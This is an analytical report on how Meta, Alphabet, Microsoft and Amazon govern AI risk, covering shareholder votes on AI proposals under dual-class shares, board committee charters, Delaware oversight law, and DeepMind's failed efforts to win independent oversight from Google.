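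504 million ÷ (4,969 million − 3,418 million) = 32.5 per cent

The official result was 10.1 per cent. At Alphabet, the proposal won about 1,511 million votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of SEC filing data that takes its totals from the company's vote filing. Page and Brin had about 7,480 million votes between them:

1,511 million ÷ (12,370 million − 7,480 million) = 30.9 per cent

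The official result there was 12.2 per cent.

The assumption about the controllers is safe at both companies. At Meta, Zuckerberg alone had nearly seven times as many votes as the proposal received. At Alphabet, Page and Brin each had more than twice as many as it received there. None of the three can have voted all his shares for it.

Deciding whose votes to remove is harder. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* removes every Class B vote, including those of other insiders and early investors, and estimates 37.6 per cent support for the same proposal. This method assumes that all Class B shareholders voted against the proposal, which may be wrong. Removing only the founders' votes probably makes the estimate too low, because it counts those other insiders as "independent" voters. The true figure for ordinary shareholders is likely to lie between the two estimates, both of which fall short of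 a majority.

### The AI proposals from 2024 to 2026

The table lists the six proposals that explicitly concerned AI at the two companies' 2026 meetings, along with two earlier ones.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Total support | Independent vote (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2024 | Report on misinformation risks from generative AI | about 17–19% | at least 53% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 12.3% | about 31% |
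| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 12.2% | 31% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Outside assessment of how to reduce AI misinformation | 9.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Oversight of AI in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 9% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data in AI | 10.1% | 32% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21% |

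For Alphabet in 2025, TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board* gives 1.54 billion votes in favour. The independent vote in the table is based on the assumption that the founders held about as many shares then as in April 2026.

Frerichs estimates that a majority of Meta's Class A shares backed the misinformation report in 2024. Frerichs lists percentages by proposal number, not subject, but the lowest for any 2024 proposal is 53.4 per cent, so the misinformation report must have won at least that. Its share of the total vote can be estimated from another proposal at the same meeting, which asked Meta to publish results by share class. That proposal won 17.13 per cent of the total vote, according to *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*, a page in the database of the investor network PRI, and 54.6 per cent of the Class A vote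 on Frerichs's estimate. The same ratio puts the misinformation report at roughly 17 to 19 per cent of the total vote.

None of the eight proposals dealt with loss of control over AI systems, or asked either company to hold back a model until someone had tested it. The misinformation proposal at Alphabet, from Vancity Investment Management, came closest to seeking an outside check. It asked the board to commission a third party to assess what more the company could do about false information. It cited a finding by NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that Google's Gemini spread false claims nearly 17 per cent of the time. The board called the assessment unnecessary, saying that an internal team had run over 350 exercises in 2025 to provoke bad outputs and that Alphabet already worked with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

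On data, Alphabet's board pointed to its internal records of where training data comes from and to a control, introduced in 2023, that lets website owners keep their content out of AI training. Meta's board described its internal risk reviews and said that the company's privacy pages explain what it trains on, including public posts and people's chats with its AI. Both boards argued that existing disclosure made a new report redundant. The sponsor had mainly asked for a regular public account of how well the safeguards work, and neither board offered one.

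### Whether share classes or weak support caused the defeats

All six AI proposals in 2026 would have failed even if the founders had not voted. The most successful, at Meta, won about a third of the independent vote. The audit committee proposal at Alphabet won only about a tenth.

Companies with one vote per share provide a second test, because their founders have no extra votes. Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious comparison, since both have this structure and invest heavily in AI. Zepralka and colleagues found that no AI proposal at any company won more than 26 per cent support in the 2026 season. AI proposals therefore failed for lack of support even at companies where founders had no extra votes. Comparing identical requests at all four companies would be more precise, because the season-wide range covers very different subjects and includes the low totals at Alphabet and Meta.

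The proposal on data had fairly strong independent support, which can't be seen in those two totals. It won 31 to 32 per cent of the independent vote, more than the best official result for any AI proposal that year. Investors may worry more about data at companies with a long record of privacy disputes, or they may find it easier to cast a protest vote when they know the proposal can't pass. The 2024 AI proposals at Apple and Netflix, which both have one vote per share, won more support than this. So outside investors at Alphabet and Meta don't seem unusually hostile to AI proposals or unusually keen on them.

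The 2024 misinformation vote at Meta is the best candidate for a defeat caused by founder control, because most outside votes favoured the report. But whether founder control caused the defeat depends on the alternative used for comparison. If Zuckerberg had not voted, the proposal would have passed. If Meta had one vote per share, he would still have voted his own stock, with a tenth of the weight. On Frerichs's estimates, the proposal would then have received between 44 and 48 per cent of the vote and narrowly failed. That calculation uses the share of votes that other investors cast at the 2024 meeting and assumes that nobody would have voted differently if the outcome had been uncertain. With a real chance of winning, the sponsors might have campaigned harder, and large investors might have voted more carefully.

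Extra votes made a much clearer difference to proposals about the share structure. A 2026 proposal to give every Meta share one vote won 26 per cent officially and about 85 per cent of the independent vote. It would have passed with about 69 per cent if every share had carried one vote, even with Zuckerberg opposed. A similar proposal at Alphabet won 31 per cent officially. Its share of the independent vote was about 79 per cent if only the founders' votes are excluded, or 96 per cent if all Class B votes are excluded.

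The founders' votes can also affect which proposals shareholders can resubmit. Alphabet's data proposal won about 12 per cent in both 2025 and 2026. The resubmission rule requires 15 per cent after a second vote, so Alphabet may be able to leave the proposal out in 2027, if Rule 14a-8 still exists. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* overlooks this threshold when it concludes that the proposal can return. Because the rule counts the founders' votes, a proposal at Meta needs nearly half the independent vote to reach 15 per cent, and about 80 per cent of it to reach the 25 per cent required after a third vote. This may be the most direct way share classes keep AI questions off a formal agenda, because a company can then legally omit a subject that a large minority of outside investors wanted to discuss.

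### What the companies did after losing votes

A defeated proposal can still change a company if directors notice who supported it. Meta's board says it considers earlier shareholder support for related topics when it responds to proposals. The company also reports that AI was one of the main subjects in its meetings with more than 50 shareholders, who held about 40 per cent of its shares.

Neither company has clearly changed its AI practice because of a losing vote. The most likely case is the proposal for a misinformation report at Meta, which had majority support among outside shareholders, but Frerichs, writing two years later, mentions only that it failed. In their 2026 replies on data and misinformation, the boards describe safeguards as existing practice and credit none of them to a shareholder vote. The votes may still have had some influence, since companies seldom credit activists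 publicly, but the published replies offer no evidence of it.

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests one success, arguing that the audit committee proposal "moved the company" before the vote and citing the risk and compliance committee that Alphabet set up in October 2025. This is unlikely, because the sponsors complain in their supporting statement about changes that Alphabet made to committee charters that same month, so they must have written it afterwards.

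The record is clearer on share structure, where the companies have refused shareholders' requests. Frerichs estimates that the proposal to phase out Meta's dual-class shares won 83.8 per cent of the independent vote in 2024 and 82.4 per cent in 2025, but Meta still has them. Frerichs's own request, that Meta report results by share class, would not have changed anyone's power. It won about 55 per cent of the independent vote in 2024, 66 per cent in 2025 and 64 per cent in 2026. Meta's board replied that its ownership tables already make the position clear. Frerichs answers that such tables show who could decide a vote, but not how anyone voted.

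Publishing results by class would cost companies little. Frerichs names Duluth Trading Company and Salem Media Group as US companies that already do it, and Nike does it for director elections. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, calls the present situation "a guessing game" and has added class-by-class results to its guidelines. For AI proposals, publication would replace estimates like those in the table with actual results and make it harder for directors to treat a 10 per cent result as a sign that few investors cared.

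### The dispute over dual-class shares

Most investor groups that oppose dual-class shares want a time limit rather than a ban. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends phasing them out over seven years, and the International Corporate Governance Network supports this. NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm whose pension plan led the 2026 proposal at Alphabet, suggested the same period but left the board free to justify a different one.

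The argument for limiting founder control is that the reasons for it weaken with time. Investors may trust a founder to build a young company, but Alphabet's founders have kept their votes after handing over its management. NorthStar's proposal also gives an example of insiders using their votes to entrench their control. Alphabet was able to create non-voting Class C shares despite opposition from other shareholders, mainly because insiders had ten votes per share. Many employees receive Class C stock, which gives them a financial interest in the company but no vote on how it handles risk.

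NorthStar Asset Management (2026) goes further, arguing that Meta's share structure has shielded management from accountability and "enabled a sustained pattern of governance failures". It is hard to show that the share structure caused those failures. Companies with one vote per share also have privacy scandals and pay large fines, and Meta's shareholders might have kept Zuckerberg in charge anyway while the business grew.

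Alphabet's board defends the structure by quoting the founders' letter from 2004, when Google went public, which promised a company "designed for stability over long time horizons". It argues that protection from short-term pressure lets managers make large bets, and gives AI as an example. Alphabet's capital spending rose 74 per cent in 2025, to $91.4 billion, the sort of expense a nervous investor might want to cut. The board adds that its chair and most of its directors are independent. Meta's board likewise says that its structure lets it focus on the long term. At both companies, however, the independent directors owe their seats to the founders' votes, so they are a weaker check on the founders than on other executives.

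The two sides disagree most about later years. A founder might need protection while a new technology loses money, and AI arguably put Alphabet back in that position two decades after its listing. A fixed seven-year limit would have removed the founders' extra votes in 2011. Supporters of a limit can reply that founders with a good plan should be able to persuade other shareholders by then. But persuading shareholders to fund data centres is probably easier than persuading them to accept a costly safety delay that may bring them no return.

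### How common such listings are and how they perform

Dual-class shares used to be fairly rare. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports figures compiled by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. In 2025, 41 per cent of companies that went public in the US had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Anthropic's 2026 listing goes further than most, with a single founders' share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote.

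In Ritter's data, which go back to 1980, technology companies with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after going public, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This is at least evidence against the claim that extra votes for founders usually cause heavy losses for new shareholders.

It doesn't show that the extra votes caused the better returns. Founders of the most promising companies can demand more control because investors are eager to buy, so the structure may just be more common at companies that would have done well anyway. Three years is also too short to test the case for a seven-year limit, which concerns what happens after founders have been in charge for a long time. Google had been public for more than 20 years when its shareholders voted on AI data in 2026.

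The figures are even less informative about safety. A share price reflects harm only as far as investors expect the company to pay for it, through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. If a developer releases a model early and other people bear the damage, its shareholders may still do well. If the developer instead prevents an accident by spending heavily on testing, its accounts show the expense but not the harm avoided. Severe accidents may also be too rare to show up in an average over past listings, most of which had nothing to do with advanced AI.

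Better evidence would come from comparing how much founder-controlled and widely held AI developers spend on testing, how often they delay releases, and how they respond when staff report a danger. Even this comparison would be far from conclusive, because there are few such companies and they differ in much besides their share structure.

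## Board committees at Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon

Shareholder votes on AI are only advisory, but a board committee can act with the board's authority. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon each make a group of directors responsible for AI risk. Their public documents are much clearer about who is responsible than about what those directors can decide.

### Where each company puts AI risk

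In 2026, the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian investor group, campaigned for an AI clause in an Alphabet committee charter. SHARE cites Microsoft and Meta as companies that already have such a clause. Amazon describes its arrangement in its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), and Alphabet described its own in reply to SHARE's proposal.

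| Company | Directors responsible | Document that assigns AI to them |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Committee charter, under responsible AI |
| Meta | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee | Committee charter, under generative AI |
| Amazon | Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee | 2026 proxy statement |
| Alphabet | Full board, helped by three committees | 2026 proxy statement |

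Meta's committee grew out of a 2019 order in which the US Federal Trade Commission required the company to set up an independent privacy committee and protected its members from removal by a simple majority. Given that history, questions about chatbots and personal data fit the committee well. It could also take up the risk of losing control of an advanced model, though that fits less easily.

Amazon's committee oversees risks from "responsible AI development and AI governance", which the company groups with environmental and social responsibility. The proxy statement sets no interval for reports on AI. It does mention regular reports on sustainability, and Amazon lists responsible AI under that heading, so the committee probably receives some reports on AI. By contrast, Amazon's Security Committee must report to the board at least once a year. Jamie Gorelick, a member of the committee responsible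 for AI, is also the lead independent director. In that role she works with management to approve the board's agendas, which gives the committee a direct route to the full board.

Alphabet's charters do not mention AI. The board adopted the *Risk and Compliance Committee* charter on 22 October 2025 and revised the *Audit Committee* charter the same day. According to Alphabet, the full board oversees AI strategy and risk. The risk committee considers AI "as needed" in its wider work on legal, operational and other risks. The audit committee handles infrastructure reliability and capacity, and the compensation committee handles AI talent.

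Alphabet's risk committee must meet at least four times a year and review the company's principal risks "periodically". It could spend every meeting on antitrust and privacy without breaching its charter. It can approve changes to the company's code of conduct, investigate any matter with full access to records and employees, and hire outside advisers at the company's expense. Otherwise it mostly reviews, discusses and recommends. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it has no express power under its charter to delay a model's release, although Delaware law would let the board delegate that power.

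Under the charter, senior managers responsible for risk can contact the committee directly at any time. Other employees have no such right, but the committee can ask them to attend a meeting. A safety researcher with a concern would therefore usually need a manager or director to raise it.

Another clause could keep AI off the committee's agenda. Under it, the committee is not responsible for risks that the board or another committee oversees directly, and the board has told shareholders that it oversees AI directly. A manager could reasonably conclude that the committee should consider AI only when the board refers it.

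Alphabet argues that full-board oversight makes accountability clearer, because AI affects almost everything the company does. Full-board oversight also brings the most technical knowledge into the discussion. But the full board includes Page, Brin and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whereas every member of the risk committee is independent. The independent directors do meet without management at each regular board meeting, which gives them some chance to discuss AI.

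The new committee came out of a lawsuit over alleged anticompetitive conduct, not a dispute about AI safety. Shareholders had sued Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf. SHARE reports that in a 2025 settlement, Alphabet promised to spend $500 million over ten years and to reorganise its compliance structure, including splitting oversight between the two committees. The October revision also removed language on civil and human rights that had been in the audit committee's charter since 2020. Alphabet says that broad categories let its committees be "nimble and flexible". There is no evidence that it removed the words to keep AI off the agenda, but no committee now has an express duty to raise AI's effects on human rights.

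### What an assignment proves

A committee's charter is good evidence of which directors are responsible for a risk, but poor evidence that they have discussed it and even weaker evidence that they have decided anything about it.

In February 2025 Google dropped its commitment not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Alphabet's audit committee had an express duty to oversee human rights at the time, which the company removed from the committee's charter eight months later. SHARE complains that shareholders cannot tell whether the board knew about the change and argues that a charter clause would help, but the clause in force at the time does not show whether anyone consulted the committee.

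Proxy statements disclose how many times committees met but not their agendas. Alphabet's risk committee met only once in 2025 because it was created in late October. Alphabet's board also told shareholders that AI is "regularly and extensively covered at full Board meetings". This may well be true, but the board was asking shareholders to reject a proposal at the time, and it gave no dates of discussions, questions asked or votes taken.

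The same caution applies to surveys of charters. SHARE cites a finding by Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, that 63 per cent of S&P 100 companies have assigned AI oversight to a specific committee. This figure doesn't measure how often those committees change a decision. Written assignment still has some practical value, because a director who wants to discuss AI can point to the charter, and colleagues can't easily reply that AI is someone else's job.

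### The duty to monitor central risks

Courts can also put a risk on a board's agenda. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court approved a settlement involving a health care company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. The judge explained that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for bringing serious problems to their attention. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it.

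*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied directors' duty of oversight to a company's central risk. A 2015 listeria outbreak from Blue Bell Creameries' ice cream killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, no regular schedule for discussing food safety and no process that required managers to report problems to it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' lawsuit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream.

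By analogy, the board of an AI developer should have a regular way of hearing about dangerous failures in its models. A plaintiff could quote Alphabet's own description of AI as "fundamental to our core operations". The precedents bind Delaware companies, which Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have long been. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts may find Delaware decisions persuasive but don't have to follow them.

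Such lawsuits seldom succeed. The *Caremark* judge called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Plaintiffs must show bad faith, so carelessness or poor judgment is not enough. Before they can question witnesses, they usually also have to persuade a court that the board could not fairly decide whether to sue. Any damages go to the company, so harm to the public counts only to the extent that it also harms the company.

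Courts have also been reluctant to apply the duty to business risks when no law was broken. Hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds and used its product to reach thousands of customers. When the attack came to light in 2020, the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware court still dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022 because the directors had assigned the risk to committees, one of which had received a briefing, and the plaintiffs had not shown that the company broke the law. An AI clause in a committee's charter could similarly protect directors from liability even if the committee did little with it.

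New AI laws may strengthen the duty. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. If directors knowingly let a company ignore such a law, a plaintiff would have a more conventional case than if the company had only broken a voluntary promise. Shareholders have already brought a comparable claim over privacy, accusing Meta's directors of failing to make the company obey a federal order. The parties settled in July 2025, on the second day of trial.

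Even a board that meets this duty can generally hear a report on a dangerous model and release it anyway.

### How shareholders can see what a board discussed

A shareholder needs a company's internal records to prove that its board never discussed a risk. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The plaintiff in *Marchand* used this right before suing, and the absence of food safety from the minutes became central to the case.

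Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect corporate records in March 2025. Shareholders can still seek the minutes of board and committee meetings, but they must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. The records they can ordinarily get are now mainly formal documents. To get others, such as emails between executives, a shareholder must show a compelling need and provide clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are necessary.

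The change weakens a claim that the board never discussed AI safety less than one might expect. Three years of minutes that never mention the subject are still useful evidence, and if the company kept no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

It is harder to find out why the board was silent. Warnings that stayed with managers will often be in emails or internal reports outside the standard set. That set includes papers given to directors "in connection with actions taken" by the board or a committee. A company could argue that this excludes a briefing on a dangerous model that directors discussed without taking action, which would make evidence of inaction harder to get than evidence of a decision.

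Companies can also demand confidentiality and black out unrelated parts of the minutes. A shareholder may therefore learn what happened but be unable to tell other investors unless the dispute goes to court.

### Votes on AI committees and charter clauses

Some shareholders have tried to make the responsibility explicit instead. Their proposals at Amazon and Alphabet all failed by wide margins.

| Company and year | What the proposal asked for | Total support |
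|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | A new committee of independent directors on AI | 9.7% |
| Amazon, 2025 | An outside assessment of how the board and its committees oversee AI | 10.3% |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Responsibility for AI in the Audit and Compliance Committee's charter | 7.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Oversight of AI in the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% |

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Rebuff Studying AI's Impact on Human Rights* (2024) reports that the AFL-CIO proposed the Amazon committee. According to the text published by PRI, the committee would have addressed human rights risks, with authority to meet employees, customers and suppliers and to hire its own experts. The federation's examples included an experimental hiring tool that had learned to favor men, which Amazon reportedly scrapped in 2018. The committee could have heard concerns that managers had not passed on, but the proposal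 did not include the power to stop a product.

Amazon responded to a parallel request for a public policy committee that year by arguing that its existing committees provided appropriate oversight. It had also just appointed Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, to the board. About 730 million votes were cast for the proposed AI committee and 6.8 billion against, according to Amazon (2024).

The AFL-CIO returned in 2025 with a milder request. It asked for an independent, published assessment of how well the board and its committees oversee AI's human rights risks, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*. Support barely changed from the federation's earlier proposal.

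At Alphabet, the 2024 proposal would have made the committee responsible for overseeing AI activities and ensuring that management fully carried out the company's AI principles. According to PRI, EdenTree, an investment manager that planned to support the proposal, thought it would merely codify work the committee was already doing. Alphabet (2024) likewise told shareholders that regular reports from the committee and senior managers kept the board deeply involved in overseeing AI.

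SHARE's 2026 proposal focused on AI risks to human rights and asked the audit committee to discuss significant AI matters with the full board. Alphabet's board replied that existing oversight was sufficient and that its directors' expertise made "prescriptive charter updates unnecessary". Support was half the 2024 level. One possible reason is that Alphabet had just moved most compliance work to another committee, so an investor who wanted a clear assignment could still think the audit committee was the wrong choice.

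Founder control doesn't explain these defeats. Amazon has one vote per share, and its two proposals won about as much support as SHARE's did among Alphabet's outside shareholders, an estimated 9 to 12 per cent. The 2024 proposal at Alphabet won roughly 19 per cent of the outside vote, assuming the founders cast about the same share of votes as in 2026.

These results seem inconsistent with another Glass Lewis finding that SHARE cites. Almost half of the US investors in a 2026 survey thought that companies should write AI oversight into a committee charter or similar document. The gap may arise because small and large funds can count equally in a survey, while shareholder votes are weighted by shares held. Investors may also support the principle without wanting to overrule a board that claims to oversee AI already.

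Both companies may now be able to exclude similar proposals under the resubmission rule, because neither subject reached 15 per cent support in its second vote. Amazon's 2026 ballot contained no proposal on AI oversight, though it is unclear whether anyone submitted one. That April, five investor groups urged shareholders to remove four directors for keeping proposals off the ballot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026). All four, including Ng and Gorelick, were current or former members of the committee that oversees AI.

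### A compulsory AI safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have an AI safety committee on the board. They base this on studies of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, each of which designed an unusual structure that they consider "conflict-laden". The requirement would set a common minimum for start-ups, whatever structure their founders chose. It would not cover Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Amazon unless lawmakers extended it to established firms.

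US law already makes some board committees compulsory. Listed companies must have independent audit committees, and large banks must have a risk committee with at least one member experienced in managing risk at a large financial firm.

One objection to adding a committee is that directors work part-time. The same three people make up Alphabet's audit and risk committees, and the audit committee alone met 13 times in 2025. One of them, Robin Washington, also chairs the compensation committee and is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. Another committee might add little unless the company recruited new members for it.

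Directors may also lack the expertise to challenge a company's researchers. Alphabet's risk committee says it does not give "any expert or special assurance", even on legal compliance. Lawmakers could require an AI specialist, as they require a risk specialist at banks, but specialists often have interests in the industry. Andrew Ng, an Amazon director, runs an AI investment fund, and Amazon has bought services from one of his companies, though its board judged the payments insignificant and considers him independent. Experts also may not worry about extreme risks. In 2015 Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

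A third objection is duplication. Other committees already handle the privacy, security, employment and legal questions that AI raises, so a separate AI committee could repeat their work or lead them to assume that someone else is doing it. This matters more at a company like Amazon than at a start-up whose only business is AI, where a safety committee would have a clearer job.

Silicon Valley Bank had a risk committee when it collapsed in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's review found that managers had not given the board adequate information about the bank's risks. A compulsory AI committee would have the same problem if it relied entirely on executives for information. A company could also avoid a requirement in one state's corporate law by reincorporating in another state, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

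Lawmakers could address part of this by requiring the committee to hear directly from safety staff, vote on the most capable models before release and record its reasons. Such votes would slow some releases, and busy directors might approve most models routinely. But named directors would have to decide on each of these releases, which none of Alphabet's current charters requires.

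## DeepMind's attempts to gain independent oversight inside Google

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, spent about seven years trying to keep its owner from having sole control over its most powerful technology. Its founders negotiated an ethics board as part of the sale to Google in 2014, and later held talks with Google about a separate legal structure. Google ended the talks in 2021. Google managers now decide whether to release DeepMind's models.

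### The 2014 ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could perform intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it.

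Hodson's account of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, who said it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. Another unnamed source said that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and neither company has published it.

The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on the board and what it discussed, and received one answer on the record. At a press conference in January 2016, Hassabis confirmed that DeepMind had convened the board and described it as "an internal board".

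Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes an early meeting of what appears to be the same body, held at Musk's company SpaceX and attended by Larry Page and Hassabis. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Isaacson that Musk left convinced that Google had no intention of limiting its own power. Musk is not a neutral witness, because he later co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google. But if the account is right, at least one outsider took part early on, whatever Hassabis meant by "internal".

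If Hodson's source described the contract correctly, the board would gain control only once DeepMind had created AGI, and would have no say over anything the laboratory built before then. Someone would also have to decide when DeepMind had reached AGI, and researchers have never agreed on a definition. In August 2026 Hassabis told staff that AGI felt "close at hand", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). By his assessment, the board's main power would still not have taken effect twelve years after the sale.

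### Outside panels without authority

DeepMind also tried a more open form of oversight for its health division, which Suleyman led. The division planned an app called Streams, which needed access to hospital records to warn doctors when a patient's condition worsened. In 2016 Suleyman set up an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology.

One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, according to several unnamed people who spoke to Hodson. They said Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind's spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that it offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise the company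 openly.

The review panel was free to speak but had no vote when Google took over DeepMind's health division in November 2018. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, but said their contracts would move to Google only if they agreed. Ordinary commercial contracts therefore gave the hospitals a veto that the panel never had.

Google's own attempt to get outside advice was even weaker. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who were to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The council could not stop a product or require Google to respond to its advice.

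Employees objected to one council member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements on transgender rights and immigration. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition for her removal, and another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The dispute was about who should advise Google, and cancelling the council did not change who made decisions. But it removed a possible source of public criticism, because Google had promised to publish a summary of the council's discussions.

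### The plan for a separate company

The founders' more ambitious idea was to change who controlled DeepMind. As Suleyman describes it in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, DeepMind would become a "global interest company" with a fully independent board of trustees, separate from the directors who ran the business. Suleyman was one of the plan's main advocates, so his account is a favourable one.

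Hassabis refused to be interviewed by Hodson but later spent more than thirty hours talking to Sebastian Mallaby for the biography *The Infinity Machine*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. These conversations are better evidence of what Hassabis wanted than of what Google had agreed to.

DeepMind's talks with Google about gaining more autonomy ended in April 2021. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which cited unnamed people in reporting that DeepMind had told its staff Google was calling off the talks after years of negotiation. The options had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Instead, an ethics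 board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's managers argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. Google's reasons for calling off the talks are less certain. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) presumes that the company wanted to keep control of the technology, and notes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI key to its future. The inference is reasonable, but Google may also have worried about the cost, or about losing researchers and intellectual property it had paid for.

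### Would the plan have bound Google?

An owner can sign away some of its power over a company, as Unilever did when it bought Ben & Jerry's, so Google's ownership of DeepMind did not by itself rule out independent control. A court can enforce such a contract if someone has the right to sue. But as DeepMind's sole shareholder, Google could replace the company's directors under UK law, so nobody could count on DeepMind to sue its parent. The 2014 agreement would have been a much stronger check if the founders or the members of the Ethics Board could enforce it themselves. It isn't publicly known whether they could.

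A board of trustees could have solved this problem, provided it chose DeepMind's directors and DeepMind owned its research. DeepMind could then have refused to license a dangerous system to Google, and Google would have had no votes to overrule that decision.

Google would still have had a great deal of influence because DeepMind depended on its money. Hodson reports that DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. DeepMind's accounts show that Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt in 2019. Trustees who blocked a profitable system would have had to expect Google to cut the laboratory's budget or computing power. Their veto would have remained legally binding, but they might have been reluctant to use it unless Google had also committed to many years of funding.

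The trustees could have withheld DeepMind's systems, but Google could have built similar ones elsewhere in the company. It had its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, and Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017.

The plan might have mattered most in April 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind in AI. An independent DeepMind could have refused to merge or demanded safety conditions in return, but it couldn't do either as a wholly owned subsidiary.

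DeepMind's founders had informal leverage. Many researchers felt more loyalty to Hassabis than to Google, and Hodson thought this gave Hassabis considerable power, since Google did not want them to leave for a competitor. That may explain why the talks lasted for years, but it was not enough to secure an agreement. Google's refusal is some evidence that the plan would have constrained it, because Google would have had little reason to reject a board it could safely ignore.

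### Who approves Google DeepMind's models now

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). However, the forum is part of management, and Google does not name the forum's members in the report or explain whether a senior executive can overrule them.

A second body, the AGI Futures Council, includes senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on AGI's long-term risks and benefits. The council gives some directors a regular place to discuss the subject, but it cannot make decisions.

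In April 2025, Google DeepMind described two other internal councils, both led by its own employees. Chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director of responsibility Helen King co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviewed the company's research and projects against Google's AI principles. Legg led the AGI Safety Council, which recommended safety measures.

The company's Frontier Safety Framework sets out how such reviews should treat the most dangerous capabilities. It defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team that researches how to improve AI, at about the same cost. If tests suggest a model is approaching one of these levels, Google prepares a response plan. Once the model reaches it, staff must write a safety case, an argument that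 the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

The February 2025 version named the two councils, along with a Google compliance council, as examples of bodies that could approve a response plan. The September 2025 version added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a critical level can be released to outside users, or put to high-risk uses inside Google, only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify that function, and none of these versions gives anyone outside management the power to decide.

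The 2026 version also leaves the internal decision-makers plenty of room:

- They can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small group of trusted testers.
- When they judge the risk of misuse, they can take into account whether similar models are already public, so a competitor's release can make Google's own easier to justify.
- They can allow further development of a model before the safeguards for its release are ready.

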